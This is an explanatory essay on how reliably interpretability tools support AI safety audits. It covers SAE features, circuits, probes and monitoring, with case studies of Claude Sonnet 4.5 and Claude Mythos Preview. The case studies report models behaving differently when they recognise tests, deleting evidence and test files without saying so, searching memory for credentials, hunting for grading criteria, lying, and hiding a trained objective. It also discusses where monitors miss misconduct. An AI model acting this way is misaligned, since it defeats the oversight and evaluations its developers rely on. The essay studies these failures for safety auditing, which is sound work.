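Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the features of several SAEs, removed near-duplicates, and used the features that recurred most often as the starting dictionary for a new SAE. After brief further training, the new SAE explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary one. The method requires training several SAEs, though a modest number was enough. The unstable features it discards tend to be rare, and an auditor may be looking for rare features. During the further training, some features moved back towards less stable directions, which suggests that those directions help with reconstruction.

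### Circuits change with the sample too

Interpretability researchers select the parts of circuits from a large pool, as they do SAE features. A circuit is a small set of a network's components and connections that is supposed to carry out one task. EAP-IG, a widely used method for finding circuits, estimates for each connection how much the output would change if that connection carried the signal from a different prompt. It averages these estimates over a set of prompts and keeps the connections with the largest effects.

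Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, repeated this on 100 resampled sets of prompts for three simple language tasks and three models. The average overlap between two circuits, measured as for LIME's lists, was 0.56, so two circuits with 20 connections each would share about 14. With newly generated prompts or paraphrases, the overlap was about 0.8. Resampling with replacement leaves out about 37% of the prompts and repeats others, so each set contains less variety, which would explain why resampling changed the circuit more than new prompts did.

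The researcher's settings can affect the circuit more than the prompts do. For one task in a Llama model, two reasonable versions of the method produced circuits with an overlap of 0.09. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its average overlap under resampling is above 0.8. They also caution that instability doesn't prove that several circuits are equally correct, since a larger sample or a more accurate estimate might show which one is correct.

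Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, traced part of the variation to the network itself. They found a separate circuit for each prompt and compared prompts that used different sentence templates for the same task. In GPT-2 small, the templates for choosing between singular and plural verbs fell into two groups, and circuits from different groups shared almost no connections. A circuit averaged over both groups combines these different circuits, and it may look stable as long as every sample contains the same mix of templates. That would explain why paraphrasing changed Méloux and colleagues' circuits so little.

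Wu and colleagues improved the estimates to address the variation that remains within one template. EAP-IG moves from one prompt to the other in small steps and weights them equally, whereas their version weights each step by how much the signal on the connection changed. Circuits from different samples then overlapped at least as much as before, and often more.

Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, use a procedure much like stability selection, but with a guarantee about changes to the dataset. Each of 1,000 runs deletes every example with a probability of, say, 60% and finds a circuit from the rest. A component enters the final circuit if more than 95% of the runs select it. If someone then replaces one example in the original dataset, this can affect only the 40% of runs that keep that example. The component's share can therefore fall from 95% to 55% at worst,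 so it still has a majority. In general, the guarantee covers

$$r = \left\lfloor \frac{\log(1.5-\tau)}{\log p_{\text{del}}} \right\rfloor$$

changes, where $\tau$ is the required share and $p_{\text{del}}$ the probability of deletion. For these settings, $r$ is 1.

The resulting circuits were smaller and often better. For an image classifier, the best certified circuits kept about 34% of the channels and reached 95% accuracy on their own classes, while the best ordinary circuits kept 70% and reached 83%. A circuit for digital watches lost components that responded to hands and wrists. Anani and colleagues reused calculations to keep the running time to about 2.4 times that of a single run.

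A guarantee against one changed example is much weaker than a guarantee against a new sample, which would change every example. With larger datasets, the guarantee could cover up to 59 changes. Certification also can't detect a bias that all the examples share. If every picture of a watch showed a wrist, the certified circuit would probably include the components for wrists.

### When to report a subspace instead of a feature

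Repeating a selection can't reveal an error that occurs in every repetition. If all of the auditor's lying transcripts came from one scenario, selecting with any half of them would favour the same features of that scenario. New seeds wouldn't help, because each new dictionary would probably contain those features too. To find the error, she would have to collect lies from other scenarios.

Failure to return has several possible meanings. The auditor's feature may be an accident of one run, or it may be one of many possible directions in a subspace that every run finds. She can tell these apart by comparing subspaces. Suppose the columns of $U$ are $r$ perpendicular directions of length one that span a group of her features, and $U'$ is the same for a group from another run. The quantity

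$$\frac{1}{r}\lVert U^\top U' \rVert_F^2 ,$$

which adds up the squares of all the entries of $U^\top U'$ and divides by $r$, is 1 if the two subspaces are the same. For random subspaces of a layer with $N$ dimensions it averages $r/N$. For a plane in 768 dimensions, that is 0.003, so a value of 0.9 would be strong evidence of a shared plane. For a subspace of 450 dimensions, chance alone gives 0.59.

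Suppose three of a researcher's five features return in 19 of 20 new runs. The other two never return, but each run contains a pair of features whose plane overlaps with theirs by about 0.9. She should report three features and one plane. She shouldn't name the two directions in the plane separately, because another run would have divided it differently. If neither those two features nor their plane had returned, she could still report that the two directions predict lies in held-out transcripts, if they do, but she would have no grounds for calling them units of the model's representation.

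If she reports a plane instead of a single feature, her classifier can use any direction in that plane and has more freedom to fit the data, so she should compare it with classifiers that use random planes. Deciding which features belong together is also a selection, and she has to make it before looking at the test transcripts. To claim that the model uses the plane, she should intervene on the whole plane, since removing one direction could leave the same information in the other.

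## Safety conclusions drawn from selected features

Auditors select features to draw conclusions about a model's safety. The auditor in our example might claim that her model represents deception at the layer she studied (presence), that her five features cause it to lie (cause), that an alarm built on those features will catch future lies (detection), or that the model isn't deceiving anyone while the features are inactive (absence). The selection must meet different requirements for each claim.

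The easiest claim to support is that the model contains information distinguishing lies from honest answers. To support it, a researcher has to show that her features separate the two in transcripts she didn't use to choose them, and that they do so better than features that only track the wording. She doesn't need a unique dictionary, since many different directions can carry the same information.

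To show that selected features cause a behaviour, a researcher has to change them and observe what the model does. She also has to make comparable changes to other features as controls, because any strong intervention can alter a model's behaviour. If she tries many features and reports the largest effect, she has to compare it with the largest effect from an equal number of controls. The result then holds for those feature directions, even if retraining the decomposition with a new seed would produce different ones. But to claim that the model's concept of deception makes it lie, she also needs evidence that the directions represent that concept.

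A detection claim does not depend on the quality of the dictionary. Even five punctuation features would make a good alarm if they became active whenever the model lied and at no other time. Anyone relying on the alarm needs to know what share of lies it misses and what share of honest answers it flags, measured at a fixed cut-off on the kind of conversation in which it will run. Measuring this requires a collection of real lies, and the model may lie in ways that nobody has collected.

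For a claim of absence, let $R$ be the set of dangerous concepts in use inside the model and $\hat S$ the set that her features cover. Significance tests and FDR limits concern $\hat S \setminus R$, the items on her list that don't belong there. A claim of absence requires

$$R \setminus \hat S = \varnothing ,$$

which means that her list leaves out nothing dangerous. A list without a single false item can still leave out almost everything.

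Every concept in $R$ must be included in the dictionary, the active set and the shortlist. If each of these steps succeeds 90% of the time, independently of the others, one concept has a 73% chance of passing all three, and five concepts have a 21% chance of all passing. The auditor doesn't need exact support recovery, because extra features on the list only take her more time to check. But the list must contain the whole support, and the methods are weakest at ensuring this. The lasso drops weak concepts, and the SAEs trained on planted features missed the rare ones.

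### The evaluation-awareness features of Claude Sonnet 4.5

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, first used interpretability methods in a release assessment in September 2025. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had behaved better than its predecessors in tests for misconduct, but it also often wrote that the situation looked like a test. One set of tests used 100 "honeypots", scenarios that offer the model a chance to misbehave unobserved. It misbehaved in none of them and remarked on being tested in more than 80%. If a model behaves well because it recognises tests, its test results are a poor guide to its behaviour in real use.

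Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for the model describes how researchers looked for internal representations of this awareness. They trained an SAE on a middle layer of a partly trained version of the model. They ran an early version and the final version on the same scenarios, and ranked the features by how much their average activation had risen between the two. One of the features they selected is number 1,016,802, so the dictionary has more than a million features.

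They chose four features from the top of these rankings: "fake or suspicious content", "fictional content and entities", "machine-generated text" and "rationalism and AI safety". (Rationalism here means an internet community that often discusses AI risk.) "Fake or suspicious content" had one of the ten largest increases on each of the four sets of misconduct tests. It ranked first on the honeypots, where the researchers measured activations only on the prompts, so the model's own remarks about being tested can't explain the rise. This is good evidence that training strengthened the feature's response to honeypots.

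The case for the other three depends more on judgement. "Fictional content and entities" was in the top ten for only one of the four sets. A feature for sexual roleplay made the top ten for three, but the researchers didn't choose it. The same lists also contain "colons after JSON field names in schemas" and "word fragments and partial tokens". So the ranking reduced a million candidates to a few dozen, and the researchers chose from those based on their reading of what the features meant.

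They added six more features by what they call ad hoc methods, such as looking for features that were active when the model said it was being tested. These have labels such as "living in a simulation or dream" and "lessons or tests from fate or God". The last four of the fourteen vectors came from pairs of prompts instead of the SAE. For example, the researchers subtracted the activations for "The following is a real scenario" from those for "The following is a fictional scenario".

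### Eight misaligned actions against none

The researchers then inhibited the vectors, pushing the model's activations in the opposite direction at every token, and ran the honeypots again. Inhibiting each vector made the model mention a test less often. For some vectors, it also led to misaligned actions, such as deleting evidence. The highest rate of misaligned actions was 8–9%, and for most vectors it was either 1–5% or zero. As a control, the researchers inhibited ten random SAE features and saw no misaligned actions. The previous model, Claude Sonnet 4, misbehaved in about 11% of the honeypots without any intervention.

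Suppose inhibiting the most effective vector produced eight misaligned actions, so that eight prompts changed, all for the worse. If inhibition did not affect the chance of misconduct, each change would be equally likely to go in either direction, and the probability that all eight would be for the worse would be $0.5^8$, or about 0.004. So inhibiting this vector almost certainly had an effect on these prompts.

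But this doesn't show that the vector's meaning mattered, since interference along an unrelated direction might have had the same effect. The comparison with random features addresses this, but it is much weaker evidence. If one vector has a larger effect than all of ten random ones, its p-value is 1/11, or about 9%, however large the effect. And if none of the ten random features has an effect, up to 26% of all random features could still have one, at 95% confidence.

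The 8–9% rate is also the best result from fourteen chosen vectors. If these were no different from random features, there would still be a 58% chance that one of them had the largest effect of all 24. Choosing the vector on half of the prompts and testing it on the other half wouldn't solve this, because a random feature with a real effect would have it on both halves. A fair test would compare the best of fourteen chosen vectors with the best of fourteen random ones. To reach a p-value of 5%, it would need 19 random groups of fourteen, or 266 vectors. With 100 prompts each, that is 26,600 responses, which a company like Anthropic can afford.

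The results for all the vectors together are better evidence than the maximum. Suppose five of the fourteen chosen vectors raised the rate above zero and none of the ten random ones did. If chosen and random vectors were equally likely to raise it, the chance of such a split would be just under 5%. With seven, it would be 1%. These figures assume that the vectors act independently, but several of the features concern fiction, and if their vectors point in similar directions, they will tend to succeed or fail together.

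The random features are also an imperfect control in other ways. They had the same length as the chosen SAE features, but the four vectors made from prompts varied in length and so have no matching control. The researchers adjusted the strength of the intervention by hand to make its effects as visible as possible without garbling the output. If they looked only at the chosen vectors when they did this, the adjustment favoured those vectors. A feature picked at random from a million may also have little to do with the prompts. The JSON feature from the rankings would be a stricter control, because training strengthened it too and it has no obvious connection with being tested.

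A second experiment supports the causal claim. An AI auditor held long conversations with the model in 50 scenarios while the researchers inhibited the same kinds of vectors at a lower strength. Inhibiting either the "fake or suspicious content" vector or the vector for fictional scenarios increased several kinds of concerning behaviour, and the strongest effects were well outside the range for random features. In one conversation, the model trained a system on user data marked "do not use" and wrote that this violated the policy. The "fake or suspicious content" vector was the one that stood out in the rankings before anyone had inhibited it, so it is less likely to have been a lucky pick.

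Anthropic notes that a vector might combine awareness of tests with a tendency to behave well, in which case inhibiting it would weaken both. The researchers consider this unlikely, since the prompts they used to make the vectors don't mention good or bad conduct and the features don't seem to encode it. In one transcript, the model deleted incriminating files without the usual reasoning beforehand, and the researchers say the intervention may simply have made it reason less well. They also don't know how awareness of tests affects behaviour. Recognising a test might just remind the model of its ethical principles, with no strategy involved.

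### From inhibited features to ordinary behaviour

Inhibition led to misaligned actions in one or a few of 50 scenarios about sabotaging research, and in none of the scenarios about financial crime. Anthropic takes this to suggest that the model is "genuinely fairly aligned" and that awareness of tests doesn't fully explain its good behaviour.

This conclusion, which is close to a claim of absence, assumes that inhibition removed most or all of the model's awareness of being tested. If a model can recognise a test in ten ways and the researchers suppress one, it may still recognise the test and behave accordingly. In an earlier version of the model, almost every vector reduced remarks about testing to zero, and misaligned actions rose much more than in the final model, in some cases above the rate for Claude Sonnet 4. Anthropic explains the difference by saying that later training made the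 model better behaved in ways unrelated to tests. That may be right, but the result would look the same if inhibition had removed less of the final model's awareness.

The researchers also asked whether the features explain the model's behaviour when nobody interferes with it. They collected ten responses to each of the 100 honeypots from the earlier version, because the final one mentioned tests too often for this analysis. Among responses that didn't mention a test, the features distinguished misaligned from aligned ones better than chance, but only weakly. They did even worse when the researchers measured activations on the prompts alone. All ten responses to a prompt share its activations, so this comparison has at most 100 independent data points.

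A feature can have a clear effect when researchers manipulate it and still be a poor warning signal. Pushing activations far along a feature's direction shows what the network does in a state it may rarely or never reach on its own. During normal operation, the feature's contribution depends on how much it varies across inputs and on everything else that affects the outcome.

Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind uses this experiment as the first case study in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk about how interpretability can help with safety. That choice seems justified, because the experiment gave Anthropic a reason to distrust good test results and to build more realistic tests. A causal claim with moderate support is enough to justify both, but not to conclude that the model behaves equally well when it believes nobody is testing it.

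### Searching for a planted objective

Nobody knows the right answer for Claude Sonnet 4.5, but Marks, Treutlein and colleagues created a case with a known answer in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They trained a model on invented documents describing 52 flaws in reward models, the programs that score a language model's answers during training. According to one document, reward models give higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate, even when it doesn't belong there. They then rewarded the model for exploiting 47 of the flaws and for hiding that it did so. The model also exploited the other five, which is good evidence that it had learned a general objective of getting high scores from reward models.

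Four teams investigated the model without knowing any of this. The three teams with access to its internals and training data found the objective. The fourth could only converse with the model and failed. The fastest team used an SAE to find features that were highly active on the invented documents, and worked out the objective from those documents.

In this case it hardly matters whether the features would reappear under a new training seed, because the team used them to find documents that anyone can read. Marks and colleagues say that a simpler search using embeddings (vectors that represent the meaning of a text) could have produced the same result. They also describe other uses of SAEs that did better than the embedding search.

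The game was probably easier than a real audit because a small part of the training data stated outright the fictional facts on which the objective depended. But it was also harder in one way, since the model had been trained to conceal its objective. Only four teams took part, and they differed in size and background, so we can't use the results to rank the methods. The game also didn't include a model without a hidden objective, so it shows that auditors can discover an objective, but not how often they would report one that isn't there, or how much a failure to find one should reassure us.

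An independent researcher later searched for signs of concealment in an open replication of this model, based on Llama 3.3 70B. The data paired each of 3,573 prompts with one answer that hides the objective and one that admits it. The researcher averaged the activations over each answer, passed the result through an SAE with 65,536 features, and compared the two kinds of answer. The researcher counted 43 features that passed a Bonferroni correction. That count needs checking, because one of the five features listed as examples has a p-value about six times the cut-off. However, most of the listed p-values are far too small to be due to chance, and the pattern recurred in a second release of the data.

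The difference disappeared when the researcher averaged over the whole conversation instead of only the answer. This may reflect the test more than the model. Both conversations in a pair contain the same prompt, so a paired comparison would cancel most of the prompt's contribution. The published code treats the two groups as unrelated, so all the variation between prompts remains as noise.

A more serious problem is that some of the features respond to the style of the answers. One was active on praise such as "That's an excellent question", and another on stock phrases about being an AI language model. In the original Llama model, which has no hidden objective, the praise feature still showed half the difference on the same answers, and another feature showed a larger difference than in the trained model. A third feature showed a difference only after the training in concealment, so it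 is the more interesting candidate. The rest of the evidence supports a claim of presence, but what is present is partly an evasive style of writing. A model that concealed something without flattering its questioner might not activate these features at all.

### Deception features that stay inactive during lies

That auditor chose features by comparing answers, but many people instead search a public SAE for features whose automatically generated labels contain a relevant word. In *The Secret Agenda*, DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025) tested such features in a game where the model secretly leads one side. The other players ask which side it is on, and it will probably lose if it answers truthfully. All 38 models in the study lied at least once.

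The researchers then used a public SAE to examine lies told by a Gemma model. The features labelled "deception and betrayal", "falsehoods in political speech", "deception and manipulation" and "misinformation in news contexts" were inactive in most of the examples. Only the feature for "secrecy in interactions" was reliably active. An auditor who treated inactive deception features as a sign of honesty would have judged a lying model to be honest.

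Even an accurate label may not show an auditor what happens when the model itself deceives, because it describes the texts in which someone found the feature. A feature that is active on stories of betrayal can be correctly labelled "deception and betrayal", but a model can lie without writing about betrayal.

DeLeeuw and colleagues also turned more than 100 deception-related features of Llama 3.3 70B up and down, but the model kept lying. Adjusting banana features did stop it from mentioning bananas, so it is unlikely that the method simply didn't work. The deception-related features may still play a part in lying, since other features may have the same effect.

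In a second experiment that seemed more successful, Llama 70B received 149 prompts designed to elicit insider trading, and its SAE activations formed visibly different clusters when it made the trade and when it refused. The features that differed most in a smaller Llama model included "quantity fields in structured data", "financial trading transactions" and "trade execution code patterns". Only responses that execute a trade contain an order with a quantity, so the features may detect the order rather than the decision to break the law. Adding prompts in which the model makes legal trades could test this.

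DeLeeuw and colleagues ran only 2 to 30 games for each model and call their findings preliminary. But they found many clear counterexamples to the general claim that labelled deception features are active whenever a model deceives, and one is enough to refute it.

### SAE features and ordinary probes

For detection, the obvious alternative to a few SAE features is a probe, a simple classifier trained directly on the activations, which needs no dictionary. Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, expected SAE features to isolate deception more cleanly, which should make it at least as easy to detect. On Gemma-2-27B, the probes they trained on SAE features performed about as well as those they trained on raw activations. Reading a short list of features may still help an auditor see what her detector responds to, but this result gives her no reason to expect that SAE features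 will catch more lies.

Both kinds of probe depend on the lies in their training data. The table gives results for raw activations taken two-thirds of the way through Mistral-Small-3.1-24B. Each number is the probability that a randomly chosen lie scores higher than a randomly chosen honest answer, so guessing gives 0.50. For the last two columns, the researchers first asked the model whether its last response was deceptive, supplied the answer "No", and measured the activations there.

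| Kind of lie | Probe on the response, trained on other lies | Probe after the question, trained on other lies | Probe after the question, trained on the same kind of lie |
|---|---|---|---|
| False claims about what the model is | 0.84 | 0.55 | 1.00 |
| Denying that it knows the user's gender | 0.56 | 0.29 | 1.00 |
| Wrong answers to questions about hazards | 0.31 | 0.44 | 0.82 |
| Denying that it knows how to do something hazardous | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.95 |

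The last two columns use the same activations and the same kind of classifier, so the difference between them comes from the training examples. The activations contain the information needed to recognise each kind of lie, but training a probe on other lies doesn't recover it. For hazardous knowledge, the score of 0.12 is far below chance because the probe consistently rated the lies as more honest than the truthful answers. Reversing its output would give a good detector, but discovering this would require examples of such lies.

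Moustafa and colleagues describe the last column as an optimistic upper bound, because the training and test examples come from the same dataset and may share cues unrelated to lying. Even so, many auditors would report a held-out test of this kind. An auditor with 200 lies from one scenario could split them correctly into three samples, find near-perfect detection on the last, and still have an alarm that goes off less often for another kind of lie than for honest statements.

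Probes are still useful when developers can collect examples of the behaviour that concerns them. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports a clear internal signal when models cheat on tasks to get a higher score, and describes probes that detect it in real time. Goodfire sells interpretability tools, so it has an interest in the result. But cheating on a coding task is well suited to monitoring, because a developer can often confirm it by reading what the model did.

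Google DeepMind's interpretability team published negative results for SAEs on practical tasks. It later announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that it had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to working directly on safety problems and measuring its progress on them.

### Monitoring Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic has continued to use SAE features, more to find suspicious episodes than as proof. The 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview describes how Anthropic monitored the model during training. Researchers began with a list of concepts, including deception, unsafe behaviour and cheating on tasks. An automated procedure generated contrasting examples of each concept and picked the matching features. The researchers also added some features they had noticed while reading transcripts.

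They regularly sampled transcripts from training and flagged any in which a feature's highest activation was in the top 1% relative to a reference set. A Claude model then sorted the flagged transcripts into groups and discarded groups in which, for example, the model being trained was only reading about deception. People read the most worrying of the remaining groups.

With a cut-off at the top 1%, each feature flags about one ordinary transcript in a hundred. If there were 50 features and they acted independently, at least one would flag 39% of ordinary transcripts. A flag is therefore weak evidence by itself, and the procedure relies on reading the flagged transcripts to remove false alarms. This is a sensible use of selected features because the final judgement rests on what the model did. In one flagged episode, a feature for "strategic manipulation" was active while the model searched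 the file system for the grading criteria and found them, a problem that readers can see without trusting the feature's label.

These examples show that the monitor can find misconduct, but not how much it misses. To estimate that, Anthropic could have people read a random sample of transcripts that no feature flagged. If they read 300 and found no misconduct, they could say with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of the unflagged transcripts contain misconduct that a reader can recognise. A million unflagged transcripts could still include almost 10,000 with such misconduct.

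The researchers also found that a feature's effect can change direction depending on how strongly the feature is adjusted. In one case, the model lacked the credentials for a task and searched another process's memory for them while a feature for "unsafe and risky code" was active. Weakening the feature made the model do the task by ordinary means. Strengthening it also reduced the search, because the model then treated it as dangerous and refused. In other cases, a moderate increase made misconduct more common and a larger one made it rarer. Anthropic suggests that such features represent both the act and its wrongness. Testing only one strength in one direction can easily give the wrong impression of what a feature does.

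Another result weakens an argument from the Sonnet 4.5 assessment. Anthropic had reasoned that because the "fake or suspicious content" feature rose during training and inhibiting it increased misconduct, the rise probably explained part of the model's improvement. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic found that the effects of individual features often changed during training and had no clear relation to how much the features' activations had risen or fallen. A feature that matters in the final model may have had a different effect in the earlier one, so the contribution of its rise can't be estimated simply by multiplying the rise by the feature's present effect.

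The inhibition experiments were better controlled this time. The researchers used three vectors, instead of fourteen, for awareness of tests and monitoring. The control vectors came from pairs of ordinary sentences, such as "The train arrived at the station" and "The train left the station", so they had the same kind of origin as the vectors under study. Inhibiting the three vectors moderately increased misaligned behaviour, mostly cooperation with people who wanted to misuse the model. It had a small effect on deception, and no transcript scored above 4 out of 10 for deception.

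### A concept that the dictionary didn't contain

One episode from Mythos Preview's training shows why inactive features can't prove that a concept is absent. The model had to make five failing tests pass without modifying any test files. Its solution broke another test, so it deleted the file containing that test and didn't mention the deletion in its report. SAE features for knowingly breaking rules were active at the time, but the researchers found no feature for awareness of being graded.

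A different tool, an activation verbaliser, did find signs of such awareness. It is a language model trained to describe activations in words, and on about 10% of the tokens in this episode its descriptions mentioned grading, with phrases such as "worry about 'penalized for deleting tests'". Anthropic's researchers are inclined to believe the verbaliser, and suspect that the SAE was too small to have learned the relevant feature. Because the SAE had features for guilt, bypassing security and many other concepts, an auditor who found no activity related to grading might have concluded that the model wasn't thinking about its grader.

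The verbaliser could also be wrong, since Anthropic warns that it sometimes invents details. The prompt for this task had told the model that most of its reward would come from fixing the failing tests, so a description could mention grading even if the model wasn't using that information when it deleted the file. The researchers didn't test whether the supposed awareness affected what the model did. In a related comparison, a probe for awareness of being tested agreed only weakly with the verbaliser, so even whether awareness appears to be present can depend on the method used.

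*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes how to train such a tool. One language model turns an activation into text, and a second turns the text back into an activation. Training rewards the pair when the result is close to the original. In an automated test with deliberately misaligned models, AI auditors with the tool did better than those without it. Auditors with the tool sometimes succeeded even without access to the training data, which the teams in the auditing game had relied on.

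Verbalising an activation removes the fixed dictionary but still involves selection. The verbaliser produces only a few of the phrases that could describe the activation, and it may omit the one that matters. As with an SAE, close reconstruction suggests that the activation as a whole has been captured, but a concept that makes up very little of the activation can be missing from the text with hardly any effect on the error.

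The main aim of Anthropic's interpretability team had been to explain neural networks fully by decomposing them into interpretable components. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 3 December 2026) reports that the team has since shifted to work that can help with safety within about 18 months, such as monitoring models for misconduct they don't mention and tracing its causes. One reason is that newer models can solve more problems without writing down their reasoning, so reading their output reveals less. Lindsey says this makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that inspect a model's activations directly.
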